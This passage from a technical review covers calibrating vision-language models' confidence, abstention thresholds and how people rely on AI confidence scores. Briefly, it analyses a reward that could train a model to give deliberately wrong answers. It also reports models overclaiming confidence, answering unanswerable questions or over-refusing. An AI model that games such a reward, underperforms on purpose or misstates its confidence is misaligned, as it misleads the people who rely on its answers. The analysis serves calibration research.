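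Scores of 0.9 for seeing and 0.3 for reasoning combine to give 0.45, compared with an ordinary average of 0.60. A low score on either part therefore lowers the result sharply.

Taking the harmonic mean of the two scores doesn't follow from probability theory. If seeing and reasoning were each 80% likely to be right, independently of each other, and the answer required both, the answer would be 64% likely to be right, but the harmonic mean would be 80%. Training can still calibrate the combined score, because the reward compares that score with the outcome. But the two separate scores aren't necessarily the probabilities that the description and the reasoning are right.

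No dataset marks every image description right or wrong, so the researchers built a substitute target for the visual score. They hide 80% of the image and measure how much the model's token probabilities change, on the view that a description grounded in the image should be sensitive to its loss. They also measure the entropy of the description's tokens, which is low when the model is sure of its wording. Their certainty score is

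$$S = \ln(\text{change when the image is hidden}) - \ln(\text{token entropy}).$$

The target is *S*, standardized within each training batch and squeezed into the range from 0 to 1. A typical description therefore gets a target near 0.5, whether most descriptions in the batch are right or wrong. The target doesn't measure how often descriptions are correct, but it ranks them fairly well. It separated correct from incorrect captions with an AUROC of 0.746, with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge.

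The table shows average results for Qwen3-VL-4B on 13 benchmarks as the researchers added each part.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.516 | 0.524 | 0.421 |
| Brier reward, one score | 0.704 | 0.694 | 0.167 |
| Brier reward, two scores | 0.701 | 0.682 | 0.164 |
| Visual target added | 0.715 | 0.751 | 0.121 |
| Penalties weighted by visual certainty | 0.727 | 0.763 | 0.098 |

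The gain came from the visual target, and then from a step that slightly increases the penalty on visually uncertain words when an attempt does worse than other attempts at the same question. Splitting the score in two did not help by itself.

ECE fell by a total of 32 points while accuracy rose by 21, about two-thirds as much. If the model was overconfident throughout before training, its mean confidence was then about 94%. After training, it was at most 83%. The model became more cautious, but most of its improvement came from getting more answers right. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that its confidence became more informative.

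Removing the images from one mathematics benchmark gave a more direct check. With VL-Calibration, mean confidence was 83% with the images and 22% without them. Mean confidence without the images was 70% before training and 53% with the one-score Brier reward. VL-Calibration's drop is large and useful, even though swapping the written description barely affects the trained model's confidence.

VL-Calibration's reward counts the squared penalty twice, which can make a deliberately wrong answer score better than an honest attempt. Leaving the visual term aside, a model that tries to answer and reports its true chance of being correct, *q*, earns *q* − 2*q*(1 − *q*), or *q*(2*q* − 1), on average. This is negative whenever *q* is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence would earn 0. Accuracy rose anyway, perhaps because the model could solve most of the training problems,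 where the reward favors an honest attempt. Using the same weights on very hard questions might train a model to give wrong answers deliberately.

### AlignVQA: letting models argue

AlignVQA, which Pandey and colleagues presented at the AAAI 2026 conference, combines a debate among VLMs with a new training loss. It handles questions with a fixed set of options, and the debate runs as follows:

1. Four different VLMs answer the question. Each has its own prompt, such as one that asks for step-by-step reasoning or one that breaks the question into smaller ones. Confidence is the geometric mean of the token probabilities.
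2. GPT-3.5 groups answers that mean the same thing, and the system records how many VLMs gave each answer and their mean confidence.
3. A second set of agents, all running Phi-4-multimodal, joins the debate. The system assigns each agent an answer at random, in proportion to how many VLMs gave it.
4. Each agent argues for its assigned answer, and the agents rate one another's arguments for logic, accuracy and clarity.
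5. Each agent reads one argument for its answer and one against, then gives a final answer and a new confidence score.
6. The majority answer wins. Its confidence is the mean score of the agents that chose it.

In the paper's example, three VLMs identify a fish as a cardinalfish with a mean confidence of 0.83, and a fourth calls it a black howler with a confidence of 0.90. A rule that picked the answer with the highest mean confidence would choose the black howler. After the debate, the cardinalfish wins by three votes to one, with a confidence of about 0.91.

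The last step ignores how many agents disagreed. A vote of four to none would also give 0.91 if the supporters' scores had the same average, even though unanimity should justify more confidence than a split. In the example, confidence in the winning answer also rose by 8 points while one agent still disagreed.

### The loss and the focal-loss claim

The training loss, AlignCal, uses the probability *p<sub>y</sub>* that a model gives to the right option and the probability *p*<sub>max</sub> that it gives to its favourite:

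$$L = p_y(1-p_{\max}) + (1-p_y)\,p_{\max}$$

It is a smooth version of the absolute gap between confidence and outcome, and it has the same fault. Take a yes/no question where "yes" is right with probability *q*, and a model that gives "yes" a probability *p* of at least 0.5. The expected loss is

$$(1-q) + (2q-1)\cdot 2p(1-p).$$

Used alone, AlignCal would train models to be overconfident, because when a model's chance of being right is above 50%, its expected loss is lowest if it reports 100% confidence. For example, a model with a 60% chance of being right has an expected loss of 0.496 if it reports 60% and 0.4 if it reports 100%.

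Pandey and colleagues add it to focal loss, which reduces the weight of examples that the model already gets right with high probability. For the probability *p* of the right option, and with their setting of 2 for the exponent, focal loss is

$$\text{FL} = -(1-p)^2\ln p.$$

They call focal loss a strictly proper scoring rule, but the true probability doesn't always give the lowest expected loss. On a yes/no question where "yes" is right 90% of the time, the expected focal loss is

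$$-0.9\,(1-p)^2\ln p \;-\; 0.1\,p^2\ln(1-p).$$

When the true probability is 0.90, the expected focal loss is 0.187 if the model reports 0.90, but only 0.088, close to its lowest value, if the model reports 0.69. Training with focal loss therefore pushes the model to report about 0.69 when it should report 0.90.

Focal loss and AlignCal err in opposite directions, which may be why they work together. With AlignCal weighted by 2, as in the paper, the confidence that minimizes the combined loss on a yes/no question is about 96% when the true probability is 90%, and about 55% when it is 60%. Both are closer to the true probability than AlignCal alone would give. The paper's tests with Gemma 3 4B on VQA-RAD fit this account. ECE was 0.178 with focal loss alone, and 0.140, 0.137, 0.188 and 0.197 with AlignCal added at weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4.

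### Does the debate earn its cost?

The table gives ECE on the yes/no questions of VQA-RAD and on ScienceQA. Dirichlet recalibration is a post-hoc method that fits a small layer to the probabilities of all the options. Pandey and colleagues fitted it on a tenth of the training data, about 180 questions for VQA-RAD. They couldn't apply it to ScienceQA because they lacked the probabilities of the other options.

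| System | VQA-RAD | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, untrained | 0.375 | 0.396 |
| Gemma 3 4B, focal loss and AlignCal | 0.137 | 0.058 |
| Debate, untrained models | 0.146 | 0.270 |
| Debate with temperature scaling | 0.117 | 0.268 |
| Debate with Dirichlet recalibration | 0.041 | – |
| Debate, models trained with focal loss | 0.073 | 0.180 |
| Debate, focal loss and AlignCal (proposed) | 0.098 | 0.055 |

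On ScienceQA, nearly all the improvement comes from fine-tuning one model. Adding the debate lowered ECE only from 0.058 to 0.055, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

On VQA-RAD, two simpler alternatives had a lower ECE than the proposed method. Dirichlet recalibration reached 0.041 without any fine-tuning, and focal loss without AlignCal reached 0.073. The proposed method was more accurate than Dirichlet recalibration (68.2% against 65.7%), and the two were effectively tied on ACE (0.095 against 0.097). Fine-tuning the models and then recalibrating them may well work best, but the published comparison doesn't include that combination.

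Using Gemma as the starting point also makes the debate's improvement look larger, because Gemma had the highest ECE of the four VLMs on VQA-RAD. Phi-4-multimodal alone had an ECE of 0.134, lower than the 0.146 of the debate among untrained models. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, another of the four, was right 69% of the time alone, more often than any version of the debate. In Pandey and colleagues' appendix, a single LLaVA-OneVision model trained with both losses had an ECE of 0.093 on VQA-RAD, slightly lower than that of the full system.

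The debate took about 40 seconds per yes/no question and 120 seconds per ScienceQA question, with the agents running one after another on a single graphics card. More rounds of debate made calibration worse, raising ECE from 0.146 to 0.188. The paper doesn't report AUROC, so we can't tell whether debate helps to separate right answers from wrong ones, which would be the best reason to spend the extra time on it.

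### Choosing a method

| Method | Data | Access | Cost | On new kinds of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt or isotonic mapping | 100–200 marked answers | Confidence scores | Almost none | May need refitting |
| Platt with hallucination score | 100–200 marked answers | Repeated answers to altered images | 20 short answers per question | Carried over among three radiology datasets |
| VL-Calibration | 12,000 problems with known answers | Model weights | 240–1,900 GPU hours, once | Uneven |
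| Focal loss with AlignCal | 1,793 or 12,000 examples | Model weights | Fine-tuning on one GPU | No published test |
| Debate alone | None | Token probabilities from several VLMs | 40–120 seconds per question | No published test |

A builder who can see only the confidence percentages a closed model writes can still use the first method. If the builder has no answers marked right or wrong, asking the model to look for faults may reduce its overconfidence, as it did for coding agents, but the builder can't check by how much.

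Recalibration assumes that answers with a given confidence score will continue to be right at the same rate. In the worked example, the mapping turns 95% into 60%. If a hospital then uses the system on harder scans, where answers scored at 95% are right only 40% of the time, the corrected score is 20 points too high, though the raw score would be 55 points too high. On easier scans, where such answers are right 90% of the time, the corrected score is 30 points too low, while the raw score would be only 5 points too high.

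Calibration gained through training can also fail to carry over to a new setting. After VL-Calibration, Qwen3-VL-4B had an ECE of 0.026 on held-out problems from the same collection as its training data, but 0.335 on MMMU-Pro, where it answered 46% of the questions correctly. Marking 200 answers from the new setting and refitting a Platt curve would probably remove much of that error in an afternoon, whereas repeating the training would take about 240 GPU hours and thousands of new problems. Refitting would also preserve any AUROC gain from the training, so a builder who has the resources for both should train first and recalibrate afterwards.

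## When should a system answer or act, and when should it hold back?

A system should answer when its chance of being right is high enough, given how harmful a mistake would be. Calculating this threshold takes one line of algebra. It is much harder to get a confidence score that can be compared with the threshold, and to keep the comparison valid once people use the system.

### The break-even confidence

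Let a right answer be worth *b*, let a wrong one cost *c*, and let abstaining be worth 0. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, answering is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If a right answer gains *b* = 1 and a wrong answer loses *c* = 4, the system should answer when its confidence exceeds 0.8. If the loss is 19 times the gain, the threshold is 0.95.

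Abstaining often has a nonzero value, *a*, which changes the threshold to (*c* + *a*)/(*b* + *c*). If a radiologist takes over the question, for a net benefit of 0.5, the threshold rises from 0.8 to 0.9. If nobody can take over and the delay makes *a* −0.5, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.7.

Suppose a VLM gives every answer 94% confidence but is right only 60.5% of the time, which is close to Qwen3-VL-8B's averages on medical questions. Since 0.94 is above the 0.8 threshold, it answers everything and scores an average of 0.605 − 0.395 × 4 = −0.975 per question. If it had reported 60.5% confidence, it would have abstained every time and scored 0.

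Recalibration prevents the loss here but doesn't produce a gain. A gain requires confidence scores that separate right answers from wrong ones. The calibrated system that gives half its answers 90% confidence and half 30% is also 60% accurate, but it would answer only when its confidence is 90%. It would average 0.5 on those questions, or 0.25 across all questions.

An error in confidence does harm only if it changes the decision. Consider a system that should answer when its chance of being correct is at least 80%, and whose true chance is 85%. If it reports 99%, it still answers, as it should. If it reports 75%, it abstains and gives up an expected score of 0.25.

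### When is a good ranking enough?

If the penalties for answering wrongly and for holding back don't change from question to question, a confidence cut-off tuned on answers already marked right or wrong can make up for poor calibration. For example, if a system should answer only when it has at least an 80% chance of being right, the best cut-off for an overconfident model might be 0.97, because answers with that score are right about 80% of the time.

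That cut-off doesn't help when mistakes become more or less serious. A hospital might accept a threshold of 0.5 for sorting images by body part but want 0.95 for ruling out a collapsed lung. If the scores are calibrated, the hospital can calculate the threshold for each question instead of having to tune one for every level of seriousness.

Comparing systems and telling a person the risk also require calibrated scores. If one VLM answers "left" with confidence 0.9 and another answers "right" with confidence 0.7, choosing the first makes sense only if both scores are on the same scale.

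A builder could instead describe the stakes in the prompt and let the model decide whether to answer. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) scores text answers so that answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above a requested threshold. At a threshold of 0.85, for example, a right answer adds 0.15 to the score and a wrong one subtracts 0.85. The paper notes that such a rule gives the model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

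Models also adjust poorly to stakes stated in the prompt. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* found that they kept giving wrong answers even when the penalty far outweighed the reward. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), which reviews this and similar work, notes that applying a threshold to the models' written confidence after they answered scored higher. It also cites the opposite error, in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when its instructions set a threshold of only 10%. It is therefore safer to apply a threshold in the program around the model than to state it in the prompt.

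### Selective visual question answering

Whitehead, Petryk and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Visual Question Answering*, were the first to treat VQA as a choice between answering and abstaining. They paired each VQA model with a selection function, which lets an answer through if its confidence score reaches a cut-off. The table shows how many VQAv2 questions their most accurate model, CLIP-ViL, could answer at a given risk (the error rate among the answers it gave). CLIP-ViL was about 70% accurate when it answered every question.

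| Confidence score | 1% risk | 5% risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest answer probability | 6.8% | 34.1% | 54.0% | 82.3% |
| Same, recalibrated for each possible answer | 12.4% | 36.0% | 54.0% | 82.5% |
| Trained selector | 15.7% | 37.9% | 55.8% | 82.7% |
| Perfect abstention | 65.7% | 71.9% | 77.8% | 87.5% |

The selector is a small network that uses the VQA model's internal representations of the image, question and answer to predict how correct the answer is. It more than doubled coverage at 1% risk but made almost no difference at 20%, where the model answers most questions even without it. A version given only the question reached just 0.02% coverage at 1% risk.

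The paper also introduced a score called effective reliability. For a wrong answer that costs *c*, each question scores

$$\Phi_c = \begin{cases} \text{accuracy} & \text{if answered with at least partial credit} \\ -c & \text{if answered with no credit} \\ 0 & \text{if the system abstains,} \end{cases}$$

and the result is the average over all questions. When answers are simply right or wrong, this is the payoff from the decision rule with *b* = 1, so the VLM that always reports 94% has a Φ<sub>4</sub> of −0.975. These are CLIP-ViL's scores, multiplied by 100, with cut-offs chosen on separate questions:

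| Cost of a wrong answer | Answers everything | Highest probability | Selector | Selector's coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.7 | 54.8 | 55.5 | 79% |
| 10 | −153 | 21.9 | 25.9 | 40% |
| 100 | −2,163 | 2.8 | 8.0 | 11% |

Perfect abstention would score 70.0 whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 100, the selector scores only 8, so most of the model's accuracy is unusable when mistakes are penalized this heavily.

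Effective reliability is lenient towards doubtful answers, because an answer that matches a single annotator earns partial credit and no penalty. Even perfect abstention has a risk of 10% under this rule, because the missing credit counts as error. A builder who considers a doubtful answer harmful should count it as wrong.

### Abstention in newer models

The models that Whitehead and colleagues tested choose from a fixed list of answers. In *SIEVES*, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) have the answering model crop the parts of the image that support its answer. A selector with 4 billion parameters then scores whether the answer is right, whether the crops show the relevant region, and whether the answer fits the crops. The selector needs no access to the model's internals, so it can score answers from closed models. The researchers trained it on the answers of a small open model and applied it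 unchanged to o3 and Gemini 3 Pro.

On V* Bench, which asks about small details in large photos, o3 could answer 23% of questions at 5% risk with this selector. With a selector trained only on whether answers were right, it could answer none. On VizWiz, a harder set of photos and questions from blind people, o3 could answer only 12% even at 20% risk. Running the selector cost less than one cent per 100 questions, while sampling four more answers to each question cost about $8.

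Those figures use the best cut-off for each benchmark, which a live system wouldn't have, so Rodriguez and Rohrbach also chose one cut-off on other questions, with a penalty of 2 for each mistake, and applied it to five benchmarks. Average effective reliability for o3 was 12.2, compared with 6.6 for the simpler selector. But this cut-off seems to have been much too strict for some benchmarks. On HR-Bench, which uses high-resolution photos, o3 scored 17.9 with the cut-off. Given its reported accuracy of 82%, it would have scored about 46 by answering everything. On MME-RealWorld-Lite, where o3 was 59% accurate, abstention raised the score from about −24 to 7.

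Questions that can't be answered from the image are a harder test. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered questions or images so that no answer was justified, for example by masking part of a diagram. The table shows results on science and engineering questions.

| System | Right on answerable questions | Abstains on unanswerable ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61% | 1% |
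| With a warning about the consequences of mistakes | 60% | 42% |
| With a second agent checking, no warning | 38% | 83% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 5% |
| With a warning about the consequences of mistakes | 62% | 37% |
| With a second agent checking, no warning | 54% | 62% |

The warning barely reduced Claude's accuracy, so Claude had been answering many questions that it could recognize as unanswerable. The checking agent caught more unanswerable questions but also blocked many correct answers.

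Abstention rates also depended on why a question was unanswerable. With the warning and step-by-step reasoning, Claude abstained on 79% of questions reworded to ask for something unavailable, but on 26% of questions where part of the image was missing. In a second set, about long documents, it abstained on 86% of questions whose evidence had been removed and 38% of questions with contradictory evidence.

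A single cut-off on written confidence didn't suit both the science questions and the documents. On a scale from 1 to 5, the best cut-off for Claude was 1 for the science questions and 4 for the documents. These cut-offs caught only 5.5% of the unanswerable questions in the science set, compared with 77% in the document set.

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) found internal features that were more active when a 7-billion-parameter VLM abstained correctly, and strengthened them before the model answered. On one benchmark, this balanced answering and abstaining better than confidence thresholds did. Thresholds remained competitive when the right answer was missing from a list of options, so one signal may not cover every reason to abstain. On spatial questions where objects were hidden or the viewpoint was misleading, no model in *Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) had both precision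 and recall above 55% for abstention.

### Passing hard questions to a larger model

Instead of abstaining, a system can pass a question to a larger model. If the small model has a probability *p*<sub>S</sub> of being right, the large one has *p*<sub>L</sub>, and the extra call costs *k*, passing the question on pays when

$$(p_L - p_S)(b+c) > k.$$

With *b* = 1, *c* = 4 and *k* = 0.5, using the larger model is worthwhile only if it is at least 10 percentage points more likely to be right than the small one. Low confidence in the small model isn't enough, because the question may be just as hard for the larger one.

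*Knowledge Exchange with Confidence* (Mozaffari, Sapkota et al., 2026) uses two confidence thresholds. The system gives the small model's answer when confidence is above the upper threshold, and the large model answers alone when confidence is below the lower one. In between, the large model answers after receiving a list of the small model's candidate answers, which gets longer as confidence falls. The system averages three small models, trained with different emphasis on difficult examples, to make the confidence scores more reliable.

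With ViLBERT as the small model and Mistral-7B as the large one, the system matched Mistral's 69% accuracy on VQAv2 while passing it only 19% of questions. But Mistral-7B works from captions, so it is poorly suited to image questions. BEiT-3, another of the small models, reached 73% on its own. The saving is modest when the large model is much better than the small one. To match the 78% accuracy of LLaVA-1.5, a large model that does process images, the system had to pass it 65% to 85% of questions, compared with 80% to 94% for a plain threshold on the small model's original confidence.

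Mozaffari and colleagues also conclude that the thresholds don't need careful tuning, because thresholds tuned for one small model lowered another's accuracy on COCO-QA by at most 1.24 points. But those models were recalibrated in the same way and tested on the same kind of question. The results from HR-Bench and from Claude's written confidence show how poorly a threshold can work on different kinds of questions.

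### How many marked answers does a threshold need?

Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, tested confidence thresholds meant to keep errors below 20% among the answers that five open VLMs gave to medical questions. When they chose the loosest threshold that met this limit on a set of answers already marked right or wrong, errors on new questions exceeded the limit in 53% of cases. When they also required a statistical margin, as SafeGround does for clicks, only 1 of 210 thresholds let errors exceed the limit. A fixed threshold of 0.8, which requires no marked answers, did so in 12 of 28 cases.

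The margin requires many labeled questions. With 250 or fewer, no threshold shared by all five models passed. Thresholds for single models did better. With 500 labeled questions, a threshold on an existing probe let through 49% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. Using half of those questions to retrain the probe reduced this share to 5%, because only 250 were left for testing the threshold. With 1,000 questions, retraining raised the share for another model, InternVL3.5-14B, from 31% to 70%. At a 10% error limit, the highest share of answers let through for any single model was about 27%.

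Calibration error predicted these results poorly. On the SLAKE dataset, 7.6% of answers passed a shared threshold when scored by the probe with the lowest expected calibration error (0.031), compared with 11.5% when scored by uncalibrated token probabilities.

The strength of a quick check on an existing threshold depends on the number of accepted answers. If 59 accepted answers in a row are right, the builder can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. Showing that it is below 1% takes 299 right answers in a row. If about 3% of accepted answers are wrong, showing that the rate is below 5% takes roughly 350 accepted answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 accepted answers.

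### Keeping the threshold valid after launch

A threshold is valid only for the combination of model, prompt, tools and users it was tuned on. Khanmohammadi and colleagues warn that their guarantees no longer hold after a change of scanner, case mix or question style, and that the hospital must then mark new answers and test again. Changing the prompt can also make a threshold unreliable. For example, the bug-finding prompt lowered coding agents' forecasts, so a threshold tuned before that change would have let fewer patches through.

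To trace such changes, the operator should log the versions of the model, prompt and tools with every case. Each entry also needs the input, the answer, the raw and corrected scores, the threshold, what the system did, and the outcome once it is known. For an agent, the log should also include the trajectory and the score before each important action.

Before an update goes live, the new version should answer a fixed set of questions with known answers. This test catches changes in the system, but detecting changes in what users ask requires a fresh random sample of real cases. User complaints can't replace this sample, because people rarely report wrong answers they believed. The sample should include cases where the system abstained, or nobody will notice if the threshold for answering has become too strict.

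Some warning signs are visible without marked answers. If a system normally answers 60% of 1,000 weekly questions, chance moves that share by about 1.5 points, so a fall to 52% means something has changed. But a steady share doesn't prove the system is still accurate. In the tests with fog and low light, accuracy fell sharply while confidence barely changed.

Only answers that have been marked right or wrong can reveal that kind of failure, and small samples often miss it. If the error rate among accepted answers doubles from 5% to 10%, an operator who checks 50 answers and raises an alarm at six or more errors will detect the change 38% of the time. An operator who checks 200 answers and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors will detect it about 86% of the time. Both rules give a false alarm in about 4% of checks, or roughly twice a year with weekly checks. After an alarm, the operator can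 raise the threshold or send all cases to people while marking enough new answers to refit the scores.

### Actions that can't be undone

How much harm an agent's mistake does depends mostly on whether someone can reverse it. If a bad edit to a file that has to be undone does a quarter as much harm as a good edit does good, the agent should make the edit whenever it is more than 20% confident that the edit is good. Trying the edit may also be the quickest way to find out whether it works, because the agent can run the tests and restore the file if they fail.

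If wrongly deleting the only copy of a database would do 999 times as much harm as a correct deletion would do good, an agent should delete it only when it is at least 99.9% likely to be right. Showing that an agent is right that often would take about 3,000 successes in a row on similar cases. Few developers will have that evidence, so a person should approve such an action even when the agent's confidence score is high.

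It is often better to make the action reversible. A backup, a delay before an email goes out, or a trial run on a copy makes a mistake less harmful, so the agent needs less confidence to act. This works only if someone notices the mistake in time. A deleted file can be recovered only until the backup expires, and a wrong figure in a spreadsheet becomes hard to correct once other people have acted on it.

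The confidence score also has to apply to the action itself, because an agent can be rightly 95% confident of completing its task and still be about to delete the wrong folder. Rodriguez and Rohrbach suggest training a selector to check whether the evidence, such as a failing test and the relevant code, supports running a command. The selector would also defer to an expert before a catastrophic command. They tested their own selector only on questions about images.

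## How does an AI system's confidence affect the people who rely on it?

People tend to trust an AI's stated confidence. In experiments, an overconfident AI led them to abandon correct answers, and an underconfident one led them to ignore good advice. Most didn't notice that the confidence was miscalibrated. But calibrated confidence doesn't always produce the best decisions, because decisions also depend on how good the person is at the task and what they know that the AI doesn't.

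### Overreliance and underreliance

Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so a person can distrust an AI and still follow its advice. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) found three competing views of reliance in recent research, so two papers that report "reliance" may not measure the same thing. The simplest definitions come from a two-by-two table.

| | Person accepts the answer | Person rejects the answer |
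|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Appropriate reliance | Underreliance |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Appropriate self-reliance |

To fill in the table, researchers usually ask a participant for a first answer, show them the AI's answer, and then ask for a final one. Suppose a participant does this for 100 yes/no questions. The AI is right on 70, and the participant's first answer is right on 60.

| First answers | Questions | Final answer matches the AI's |
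|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 45 |
| Only the AI right | 25 | 15 |
| Only the person right | 15 | 6 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 |

The person ends up agreeing with 21 of the AI's 30 wrong answers, which gives an overreliance rate of 70%. They reject 10 of its 70 right answers, an underreliance rate of 14%. But the person had made the same mistake on 15 of those 21 wrong answers before seeing the advice, so the AI didn't cause those mistakes.

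*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two measures that leave out such cases. Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) covers questions that only the AI got right at first, and relative positive self-reliance (RSR) covers those that only the person got right:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{only the AI was right}} = \frac{15}{25} = 0.60$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{kept their own right answer}}{\text{only the person was right}} = \frac{9}{15} = 0.60$$

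By these measures, underreliance and overreliance are both 40%, so the same behaviour can look like heavy overreliance or an even mixture of the two errors, depending on the measure. Simpler measures don't separate the two errors. The person switched on 21 of the 40 questions where they first disagreed with the AI, but that figure would be the same if every switch had been a mistake. Their final accuracy is 69%, which is better than their own 60% but no better than the AI's.

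All these rates depend on how decisions turn out. If an AI's answer has a calibrated 90% chance of being right and the person alone would be right 60% of the time, following the AI is sensible, but one time in ten it will still count as overreliance. A rate of zero is therefore an unrealistic goal, and the rates are most useful for comparing groups who receive the same answers with different confidence scores.

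### What a 10-point error does

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) made that comparison with 252 people recruited online in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*. Participants saw a photo and decided whether it showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's answer, with its confidence as a percentage, and could change their own. People working alone were right on 65.1% of the photos.

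The AI was a script that was right 70% of the time in every group. Its average confidence was 60% in the underconfident group, 70% in the calibrated group and 80% in the overconfident group. Individual scores were up to 15 points above or below the group's average. Each participant did 10 practice photos, answered a survey about the AI, and then did the 30 photos that counted.

In the first experiment, participants got no feedback during practice. In the second, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, marked each practice answer, and reported the AI's overall accuracy at the end of practice. Each experiment had 42 people per group.

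| AI's average confidence | Told about calibration? | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | No | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 points |
| 70% | No | 5.7 | 2.1 | 11.9 points |
| 80% | No | 5.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 points |
| 60% | Yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 7.0 points |
| 70% | Yes | 5.7 | 2.0 | 12.5 points |
| 80% | Yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 8.0 points |

The accuracy gains come from the paper. The two middle columns show averages per 30 photos, calculated from those gains and the paper's "disuse rate" on the assumption that people who changed their answer always changed it to the AI's. These averages are easier to interpret than the disuse rate, which was 73% even with calibrated confidence but includes every photo on which the person had already given the same correct answer as the AI.

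Without feedback, people using the overconfident AI corrected as many mistakes as people using the calibrated one, but they also abandoned more of their own right answers. People using the underconfident AI passed up about two corrections per 30 photos. Overconfidence and underconfidence each removed roughly 40% of the benefit of having the AI, and both differences from the calibrated group were statistically significant.

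Few people noticed that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, 12 of 42 recognized the underconfident AI and 11 of 42 the overconfident one. Random guessing would have produced about 14 correct answers in each case. Most people thought the confidence scores were about right, which is understandable because they could check them only against their own uncertain answers.

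With feedback and an explicit statement, about three-quarters of people identified the miscalibration correctly, but knowing about it helped them little. People warned about overconfidence lost half as many right answers as before (1.7 instead of 3.5), but they also made fewer corrections (4.1 instead of 5.6), and their overall gain in accuracy didn't change significantly. Trust in the AI's predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although its accuracy was the same.

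The wording of the warning may have contributed. Its example described an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Someone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average stated confidence of 80% would expect it to be right 60% of the time, less often than people were on their own. But this can't explain the results for the underconfident AI. The researchers told participants in that group that the AI was better than it claimed, and they still trusted its predictions less than uninformed participants did. Li and colleagues suggest that people judge an AI as they would a coworker, and read low confidence as a lack of skill.

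The researchers randomly assigned people to confidence levels but ran the two experiments separately, so comparisons between the experiments are weaker than comparisons within each. The results still support correcting the scores rather than warning people about them, because software can subtract 10 points from every score without making anyone doubt the answers.

### Reading confidence from words

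Chatbots usually don't show a confidence percentage, so readers have to judge from the text how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared readers' judgements with the models' own confidence, calculated from token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The 301 participants read each question with the model's answer and explanation, but not the token probabilities, and estimated the chance that the answer was right.

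Readers given ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Readers' calibration error was also much larger than the models', and on the multiple-choice questions most of that error was overconfidence.

The choice of questions probably exaggerates that overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions spread roughly evenly over the models' confidence levels, so doubtful answers were more common than in ordinary use. GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of its questions correctly. A reader who had learned from experience that chatbots are usually right would have been overconfident here. The choice of questions doesn't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on how readers ranked the answers.

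In a second experiment, the researchers paired each answer with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure", and with a long explanation, a short one or none. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

Readers gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, but the extra text didn't help them spot mistakes. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference. Both figures are low partly because the wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's real confidence.

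Different participants had seen the same question with different wordings, so the researchers could simulate a model whose wording matches its confidence. When the model's confidence in an answer was low, they kept only the estimates from people who had read "I am not sure", and they likewise kept the estimates for the matching wordings at medium and high confidence. In this selected data, readers' calibration error fell and their AUROC rose for all three models, though gaps between readers and models remained.

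None of the participants in the experiment used a model that chose its own wording this way. A reader who sees such a model hedge on only some answers might start to ignore the phrases or learn to interpret them better than the participants did.

Telling a model to sound unsure can also change its argument. One question was what two carts have in common just after they collide and stick together. The answer is their velocity, but when told to sound unsure, GPT-3.5 wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader may lose confidence because of the bad reason rather than the hedge. The replies with only a hedge avoid this problem.

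Matched wording helped participants judge the model's answers, but it did not make their own answers more accurate. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they chose the same answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only if the reader has a better way to find the answer, such as looking it up or asking someone who knows.

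### The same hedge in another language

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose between relying on the reply and finding the answer themselves. Each person did half the questions in English and half in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people per language.

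The table shows how often they relied on strongly worded replies, and how often such replies from GPT-4o and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B were wrong on a separate set of exam questions.

| Language | People relied on strong wording | GPT-4o wrong | Llama-3.1-8B wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66% | 11% | 38% |
| French | 55% | 16% | 63% |
| German | 62% | 15% | 77% |
| Japanese | 79% | 15% | 70% |

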